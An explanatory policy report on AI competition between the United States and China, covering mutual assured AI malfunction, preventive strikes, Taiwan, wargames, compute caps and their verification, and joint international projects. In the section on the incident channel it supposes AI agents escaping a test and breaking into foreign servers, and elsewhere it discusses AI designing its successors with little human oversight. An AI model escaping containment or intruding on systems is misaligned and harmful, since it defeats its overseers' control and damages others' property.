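The threat of such attacks could nevertheless keep the peace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their account, rivals would sabotage the project of any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and because every state knows this, none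 would make the bid.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney restate the argument step by step, assuming the United States leads. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate even a nuclear-armed rival. China would rather risk war than let that happen, and the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. Neither therefore races, and the two stay at peace. The same reasoning would apply if China led.

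Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, meaning that a state discourages an attack by threatening to retaliate. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, in which a state refrains from trying something because it expects to fail. Because the attack on an AI project would come before the project had harmed anyone, MAIM amounts to a standing threat of preventive attack.

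The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to stop. It also lets the attacker find out whether a small attack is enough, which matters because nobody knows how well any of these responses would work.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

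- The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing a line.
- Others can see when it crosses that line.
- The rival knows where the line is.
- It believes that the threat would work.
- It believes that others would carry the threat out.
- The threatened harm outweighs what it hopes to gain.
- Its leaders pay attention to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM falls short on most of these, and other critics mostly agree with him about where the trouble lies.

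### When would a government strike?

Under nuclear deterrence, a nuclear attack triggers retaliation, and such an attack is hard to mistake. Hendrycks has suggested a comparable line for AI. A state would cross it by using thousands of AI systems to fully automate AI research, with each generation designing the next. He thinks this would probably take months and be visible to rivals, who could then disrupt it.

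MIRI objects that the process might move too fast for rivals to notice and respond, and that a line so close to superintelligence leaves almost no room for error. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could approach the line in steps, each too small to justify an attack. Later events support this. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research that Claude "leads" grew from almost nothing to over a quarter within months. If China had decided to act when AI took over research, it is hard to say in which month it should have acted.

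A stricter line would forbid models that could automate AI research, not just their use for that purpose. But a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so the ban would catch many commercial products. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools, so a model permitted in January might cross the line by June.

Rivals would also have to measure all this from outside. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could estimate the speed-up there only very roughly. A foreign intelligence service would need to get a more precise estimate from stolen documents and intercepted messages before its government risked a war.

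Supporters of MAIM think critics underrate those services. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that China will watch American projects closely and says American companies' security is probably not good enough to prevent it. But it adds that Beijing might see exactly what the Americans were doing and not be alarmed, because influential Chinese experts are more sceptical than American ones that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence.

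*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, argues that national security officials will understand what is at stake. It adds that even a leading state's allies would have reason for alarm if that state let AI design its own successors with little human oversight, because they would suffer too if nobody could control the result. More states would therefore have reason to object, though an ally is more likely to complain than to attack.

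The supporters also say that governments can define the lines gradually, by talking to each other, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds the demand for inspections circular, because a government can't threaten to punish what it can't see, and under MAIM it could see it only after the threat had secured inspections. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

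### What an attack would achieve

Critics doubt that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. A developer can restart a failed training run from the last good version, and can rebuild damaged sites or move the work elsewhere. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, raised early doubts about the proposal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written later by one of the three, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

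But a delay might be enough for a government that only wants to avoid falling behind. The American lead over China is a matter of months, so an attack that set American companies back half a year could erase much of it. China might be satisfied with that, at least until the United States did the same in return.

The threat of delay is less useful for deterrence. If a state believes that superintelligence would make it permanently secure, it will accept some sabotage to get there. To stop it, a rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on power supplies or military bases. MIRI warns that MAIM would then depend on punishment, which is usually less stable than denial and more likely to escalate.

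The target might also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders would have to weigh the risk of such a response against a danger from AI that might never materialise. Firing missiles at a data centre would also break a strong convention, since the world treats that as an act of war but sees training an AI model as legitimate business.

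Defenders of MAIM reply that the largest AI projects still need enormous concentrations of computing power, which rivals can find and damage. One defender, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepts that this could change as AI needs less centralised computing. He or she suggests that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated and visible if they value the stability that comes from being vulnerable to each other. The same commenter counts stealing a model as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft is less likely than a strike to start a war, and a weaker state can benefit from it without destroying anything.

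In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Mueller notes that deliberately making American AI easy to disable would be hard, both physically and politically, because it is spread among many private companies with a lot of spare capacity. Data centres left exposed to reassure China would also be exposed to everyone else.

### Small attacks are harder to deter

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its projects so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or keep its rival satisfied enough with the status quo that it doesn't want to attack. He recommends combining them but warns that they can work against each other. A state can't fully protect its projects while also leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rival, and the forces it needs for retaliation may frighten that rival.

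Each approach has a weakness. Protection is expensive, the state pays for it in advance, and an attacker can choose any point that is still unguarded. The threat of retaliation works well against large attacks, because nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but poorly against small ones whose source is uncertain. If an attack costs very little and the attacker expects to escape blame, it may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Reassurance depends on reputation, which changes slowly, and an adversary will probably believe a state's actions over its words.

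This makes a campaign of small, deniable attacks more likely than a bombing raid. Mueller thinks great powers will usually be able to deter one another from starting a major war, as they have for the past 80 years, but he warns that a small conflict can grow into a big one. Rendall and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If hackers have secretly compromised a country's systems, its leaders may enter a crisis believing they are stronger than they are, and both sides may then expect to win.

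The steps that would best reduce this risk neither threaten a rival nor require a state to leave itself exposed. Mueller singles out better methods of tracing attacks, which make retaliation more credible, and spare capacity, which makes any single attack less useful. Neither would help a state attack anyone. Frelinger and Mueller base their proposal for getting through the arrival of AGI on this kind of resilience, which would be useful whether or not MAIM could work.

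### Who would have most reason to attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which the arrival of AGI could lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

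The earlier example helps explain why. Suppose the state with AGI would win a war today with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 once its rival has caught up. With everything else unchanged, attacking is the better choice unless *c* exceeds 0.8, twice the threshold for the state that was trying to stop AGI. The state with AGI is stronger when it decides, so it can accept greater losses from a war. It also knows that AGI is possible, whereas the other state had to rely on a forecast.

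A state with a monopoly on AGI may still choose not to attack its rivals, as the United States did during its four years as the only nuclear power. If AGI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Fearon argues, that state would have even less reason to attack a nuclear-armed rival than the United States had then.

Whether a state would attack depends largely on how powerful its leaders believe AGI will be. The newsletter Import AI draws a dilemma from the RAND research. Experts who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could make preventive attack more likely, but not telling officials would leave them unprepared. Silence would also hurt safety, because people take it more seriously when they believe in AGI.

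China might not want to stop an American project at all. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and then try to use AGI better. An attack would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race invites attack, described earlier, assumes that both governments expect superintelligence to be decisive, and it is far from clear that Beijing currently does.

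A few people in Washington are also already thinking about a US attack on China's AGI projects. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, suggests that officials rehearse how and when they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, includes military strikes on data centres among the options the government should examine. The arms analyst William Hartung called striking Chinese data centres over what they might do in future "the height of recklessness". Examining strikes is far from choosing them, but Chinese officials can read the report and might see it as a threat.

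### Taiwan

China could damage American AI without attacking the United States directly, because blockading or invading Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips. China would lose less than America, since export controls already limit how many of the best chips it can buy.

Cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan would have a large but slow effect. If the world's stock of AI computing power would otherwise grow about 2.6-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave it at less than 40% of its expected size. But installed chips would keep working, and the United States has most of them. The cutoff would therefore do more to stop a sprint that was several years from success than one only months away.

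Economic pressure could push China to gamble on an attack. Mueller compares a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the AGI race to Japan in 1941, whose leaders attacked the United States out of strategic desperation. One of the main causes was an American oil embargo. American chip controls are much less severe, since China can make some of its own chips and has lately shown little interest in buying those the United States does allow. The comparison would be closer if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would decide the balance of power and that they could not reach it in time.

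A state might also attack a rival's AI projects during a war that began for other reasons. China and the United States could go to war over Taiwan, and either might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces. Iran's strikes on Amazon make this easy to imagine. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to add to existing tension and make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. An attack on AI projects is probably more likely to come during such a war than as a sudden strike in peacetime, because the two countries might already have broken the taboo against bombing each other's territory.

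### What happens in exercises

Because no AGI crisis has happened yet, some researchers have simulated one in tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and AI companies. Abecassis has seen several of these exercises. In MIRI's account, the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that his sample is small.

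MAIM only partly works in these games. Players attack each other's projects, as Hendrycks and his co-authors predict, but the threat of attack doesn't persuade anyone to stop. The result is surprisingly stable, perhaps because the people who run an exercise decide how much damage each attack does. If they assume that sabotage only causes delays, the game can't test whether it could do more.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, which Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues ran over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game, and cybersecurity was often critical. Players made international agreements fairly often but had difficulty making them last.

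*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises called "Day After Artificial General Intelligence", in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an important advantage to the first state to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

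Real leaders would probably be more cautious about attacking a nuclear power than players in an exercise, who risk nothing and know that the organisers have arranged for something dramatic to happen. The RAND result is still worrying, because the participants most inclined to act aggressively also wanted to skip the procedures that let officials question whether the threat was real.

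## Could rivals agree to slow down and check that each complies?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit anything it builds. If they agreed to limits, inspectors could probably detect a sprint that used most of a country's chips, but they could not yet reliably find a training run of today's size inside a commercial data centre. A ban on using AI to do AI research would be even harder to enforce.

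### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The current talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. An earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Beijing treated the Geneva talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington sent security officials to discuss the technology's risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

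After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). By July, China was asking for technical rather than political discussions, Quartz (2026) reported.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the governments to alert each other to AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

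*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) compares the dialogue to the Cold War's "red telephone", but neither government has defined an incident, and it is unclear what each would have to tell the other. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but that still leaves hard cases. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese servers. Washington would have to admit a failure and reveal how capable the agents were if it reported the break-in, but Beijing might take it for an attack if Washington stayed silent.

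Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described the result in three different ways, according to AsiaOne. He said first that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would cover every shot by an air-defence system, while the last would let AI choose thousands of targets once a general had approved the campaign.

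Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention the military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers more weapons, but so far the only evidence for it is one American official's spoken account.

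The table compares how each government has described these agreements.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control | No major military operation without a human | AI "always remains under human control" |
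| Worldwide rules | No drift towards "global governance" | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" and "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The wording could matter later, because a treaty has to define what it limits. American officials now use the term for all AI, so a treaty that banned "super intelligence" without defining it would also ban chatbots.

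The last row of the table shows a deeper disagreement over global governance of AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the September summit ended, a Chinese spokesman called for a global system of AI governance centred on the UN (吴 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). China gives up little by asking for such rules, because it expects Washington to refuse them.

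Trump has consistently opposed limits on AI. In September he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as opposition to guardrails. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

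Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The programme in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" under innovation, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reports that American officials had cut back the agenda by July and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting, so an agreement to limit AI would be a surprise.

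More modest progress is possible. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the dialogue to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" about incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control is not yet a suitable model because the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Shared testing could help with both problems, since governments that measure a danger the same way are more likely to agree on its size.

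### Why companies can't simply slow down together

Some of the pressure for a slowdown comes from the companies themselves. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. By September, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements of this kind amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

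American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members must not compete on price because cheap work would endanger the public. Executives who say publicly that they would like to slow down are on much safer legal ground than those who privately set a date. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

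A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with their competitors. But it would bind only companies the United States can regulate, and their lead over Chinese companies is so short that they would lose it in a long slowdown.

### What a stronger agreement could limit

The most common proposal is a cap on the compute used for a single training run. Governments already use compute thresholds, though only to decide who must file reports or follow extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a 2025 California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶.

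Actual caps vary enormously. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, which is slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed draft treaties, sets the limit a thousand times lower:

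- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Developers may carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if inspectors monitor them.
- Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors can watch it.
- Members restrict research that would make AI training much more efficient or help people evade inspection.

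The 16-chip threshold follows from the cap. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration could exceed the cap only very slowly. But 16 chips fill only two ordinary servers, so the register would include many universities and small firms. The cap would also rule out new models as large as DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024, which took roughly three times as much computation to train. People could keep using existing models. Governments would accept these rules only if they thought the danger was extreme and close.

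A cap on training runs would still allow thousands of AI agents to do research. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict this work as well as training, because the agents also run on chips. But each country's share would be hard to set. If the United States and China froze their present stocks, the United States would keep about seven times as much computing power as China, while an equal ceiling would require it to retire most of its chips.

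A third group of proposals would limit automated AI research, the process that many people expect to produce superintelligence. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule addresses the danger directly, but compliance would be hard to check because researchers already use AI for much of their work. An inspector would have to judge how much of the thinking a person had done, and a developer could claim that clicking a button once a week counted as explicit approval.

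The broadest proposal is to ban superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The proposal is easy to agree with because it would not restrict ordinary AI. But nobody can inspect a data centre for a superintelligence that does not yet exist, so a working treaty would have to limit compute, chips or research instead.

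### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would probably begin with chips, because very few factories can make the best ones. They could record each chip's serial number as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors. Chips already in use are harder to trace, because inspectors would depend on sales records and owners' declarations, and the paperwork for some chips is false or missing. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

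Inspectors would visit the registered sites, count the chips and compare the total with the register. They would also need the right to visit unregistered sites at short notice, or a state could cheat by leaving a building off the register.

Electricity use can help rivals decide where to look. Satellites can photograph substations and cooling equipment and detect waste heat, and power companies know who their largest customers are. These methods are good at finding large undeclared data centres, but they can't show what declared sites are being used for.

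Agreeing to slow down and checking compliance is the hardest step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen pieces to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a chip's fingerprints matched no declared run, someone had used it for undeclared work. The method requires chips that their owners can't tamper with, and a way to repeat the work without exposing the developer's secrets.

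Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas small groups of chips can serve customers almost independently. But reinforcement learning weakens this distinction, because the model spends much of its training attempting problems, which uses chips in nearly the same way as answering customers.

Finally, people inside a secret project could report it. If each of 1,000 staff had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would speak up is over 99%. A treaty could raise the odds by requiring rewards, legal protection and asylum for whistleblowers. But the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that such estimates may be far too high. It employed tens of thousands of people for some 15 years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described it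 to Britain. If 30,000 people worked there, that is one defection per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff could run for three years with less than a 1% chance of exposure. American AI companies leak far more than a Soviet closed city did, so a treaty that depended on whistleblowers would constrain the United States more than China.

No single method of checking compliance is good enough, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. If each method had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, and they failed independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one caught it. A state that hid a project well might defeat several methods at once, so the true figure would be lower.

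### What a hidden training run would look like

Suppose a state wants to carry out a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That requires about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ a second with 16-bit numbers, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% utilisation, so the state needs about 29,000 chips. Including servers and cooling, each chip draws around 1.4 kilowatts, for a total of about 41 megawatts.

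| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips for 100 days | Power | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 0.0007% |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 0.007% |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | 0.07% |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 410 megawatts | 0.7% |

Using 8-bit numbers, as Berg and Ho assumed, would halve the chips and power needed. A cheater could also spread the work over 1,000 days and need only a tenth as many chips.

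A new 410-megawatt site in the countryside would be hard to miss. A 41-megawatt one is about the size of an ordinary commercial data centre, and a run at MIRI's limit would fit in an office building. A cheater may not need a new building, because the 10²⁶ run would use 4% of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre that serves customers.

Better algorithms make compliance harder to check every year. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,700 next year and 1,100 in three years. Those 1,100 chips would draw 1.5 megawatts, or about 0.6 megawatts if chips also became 40% more energy-efficient each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, a treaty would have to cut its cap by two-thirds every year or slow the research that improves algorithms. This is why MIRI's draft restricts that research, which is probably its least popular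 part. Progress in algorithms might slow under a cap anyway, because researchers often need large experiments to test an idea.

A state can also split a training run among many sites. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and compare results only occasionally. It cut communication about 500-fold in their tests, though with far smaller models than today's. If the method works at scale, a cheating state could place 1,000 chips at each of 29 sites, and each site would draw 1.4 megawatts. Power monitoring would be nearly useless against this, so inspectors would have to rely on the register of chips.

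The next table shows how ready the main methods are.

| Method | What it can find | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | In use, by researchers as well as spies |
| Counting chips at the factory | New chips that go missing | Makers keep records, but no inspectors check them |
| Visits to data centres | False declarations | Routine for nuclear sites, untried for AI |
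| Location checks on chips | Smuggled chips | Nvidia has built optional software, which owners can decline |
| Fingerprints of training runs | Secret training at declared sites | Needs development |
| Tamper-proof monitors on chips | Forbidden uses of any kind | Needs development |
| Whistleblower protection | Anything staff know about | Possible now, but weak in secretive states |

Most methods for finding a building already exist, but most of those for showing what is happening inside it still have to be developed. The two governments could develop these missing methods together before agreeing on any limit, which would also fit China's preference for technical talks.

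### What happened to earlier agreements

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the nearest precedent for a cap on expensive hardware. It limited the total battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3 and capped each ship at 35,000 tons. American codebreakers had read the Japanese government's instructions to its negotiators, so the US government knew that Japan would accept the smaller share. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

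The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended a costly race in battleships, but the navies moved much of their competition to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of those ships and not their number. A cap on training runs could similarly push AI developers towards agents that do more of their computing after training. Many Japanese officers resented the treaty's ratio, which allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. If the United States and China froze their present stocks of chips, China would have to accept a worse ratio than Japan's. The United States might have to offer something large in exchange, such as an end to some of its export controls.

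The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The agreement didn't limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and added thousands. They later corrected some of the agreement's flaws.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors watch. For 13 years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at a chip factory could work similarly. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of testing a forbidden missile.

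The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. After anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Efforts to add inspections to the treaty failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might have exposed the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence work. AI companies would raise the same objection. Biological inspections might not have worked well anyway, because a laboratory can make a vaccine and a weapon with much of the same equipment.

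Inspectors can count the hardware that the largest AI training runs depend on, much as they can count missiles. But automated research, and smaller runs that use better algorithms, leave as little trace as a biological weapons laboratory. Each year, as algorithms improve, more of the danger comes from work that is hard to detect, so an agreement would be easier to check if states made it soon.

### How big a breach would matter?

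Even good inspectors would miss something, so the parties would need to know how much cheating they could tolerate. A state with 29,000 hidden H100s, using today's methods, would need 940 days to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra. If inspectors had a 50% chance each year of discovering the project, it would have about a one in six chance of staying secret that long. If it did stay secret, the state would have a copy of a model from 2026, which would give it little power to dominate other states.

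To train a model with 100 times Astra's compute in one year, a state would need about 7.5 million chips, more than China has in total, and over ten gigawatts of power. If AGI requires a leap of this size, a state could not hide an attempt to cheat, and inspectors could miss small breaches without much harm.

The answer changes if AGI mainly needs better ideas. After two years of progress at the usual rate, a developer could match Astra with about 10²⁶ FLOP, which 29,000 chips can perform in 100 days. A hidden project that also made its own discoveries, perhaps with the help of AI researchers, could get further. Such a breach could be decisive, and inspectors might well miss it. Nobody knows which case is right, so careful negotiators would have to plan for this one, even though a treaty based on the first would be less expensive.

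How much cheating an agreement can tolerate also depends on what the honest states are doing. A cheating state needs only modest progress to get ahead if the others have stopped all work on advanced AI. If they are still working slowly on better and safer models, the cheating state has to advance faster than they do with a small fraction of their chips. A slowdown is therefore more robust against cheating than a complete halt, though it leaves less time for safety research.

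### How fast could a halted race restart?

States have quickly restarted arms races after pausing them. From 1958 the nuclear powers informally suspended nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union prepared to resume while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961 and carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. When naval limits expired at the end of 1936, Japan had long been designing the battleship *Yamato*, which far exceeded the old limit of 35,000 tons. It began building the ship within a year.

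If data centres kept serving customers during an agreed halt, the United States could train a forbidden model using 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. It could move 290,000 chips, less than 1% of its stock, to a training run within weeks, and the run would take another 100 days. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

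Destroying chips would not help much if the factories survived. Total computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the past year, so chipmakers supplied roughly 60% of today's stock in that year. At this rate they produce another 290,000 H100-equivalents in about four days. The parties could gain more time by limiting the factories' output or by removing the fast connections that large training runs need. They could also move chips to jointly guarded sites, but each party would have to trust whoever controlled access.

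Being able to restart quickly also protects a state that complies. If Washington discovered a secret Chinese project, it could begin its own within weeks, so Beijing would gain less by cheating. The United States has more of this protection than China because it has far more chips to restart with. China would be safer under a treaty that made restarting slow for everyone, while the United States would have reason to prefer one that left its chips running.

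## Would a joint international project remove the pressure to race?

A joint project would end the race to AGI only if the United States and China both joined it and stopped comparable work outside it. Most detailed proposals start with an American-led alliance, which would be easier to form. But the members of such an alliance are hardly racing one another, and the main rivalry, between the United States and China, would remain. When the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, the negotiations failed within a year.

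### How sharing a project could end a race

States fear a rival's AGI because the rival could keep it for itself. If two states build one AGI together, each can see what the project is doing, and both get the result at the same time. Neither has to hurry to beat the other, so they can stop to fix a safety problem.

Sharing could also make racing less tempting. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the temptation depends on the gap between what the first state to reach AGI gets and what the other gets. In an earlier example, racing gained a state 0.4 and carried an expected loss of 0.1. If the winner shared enough to shrink the gap by four-fifths, the gain would fall to 0.08, so a state that trusted its rival to hold back would do better by holding back too. But a state that secretly built its own AGI would have little reason to share it. A joint project therefore has to prevent outside projects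 as well as reward its members.

### The main designs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. It would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, with its most sensitive systems cut off from the internet. Its staff would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger models only after proving the earlier ones safe. All members would share the first products, which would be narrow tools for science and medicine. Persuading states to accept a ban on all other such projects is probably the hardest part, and Hausenloy and colleagues did not address how to do it.

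CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, offers a looser model. Its member states, 23 by Chatham House's count, fund it and gain equipment that few could afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar European institution for trustworthy AI, costing €30–35 billion over three years. Its average annual cost would be around a tenth of the yearly sum that Berg and Ho treated as equivalent to the Manhattan Project. The institution would not stop anyone else's project, so it would do little about a race between the United States and China.

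Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks instead at Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to score a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and keep the telephone company AT&T from having a monopoly. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Members made most decisions unanimously. The network covered every continent by 1969.

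Intelsat shows that a dominant state may share a valuable technology if it keeps most of the control. But armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so Intelsat's members never had to share the military uses. The military uses of AGI would be much harder to separate from the civilian ones.

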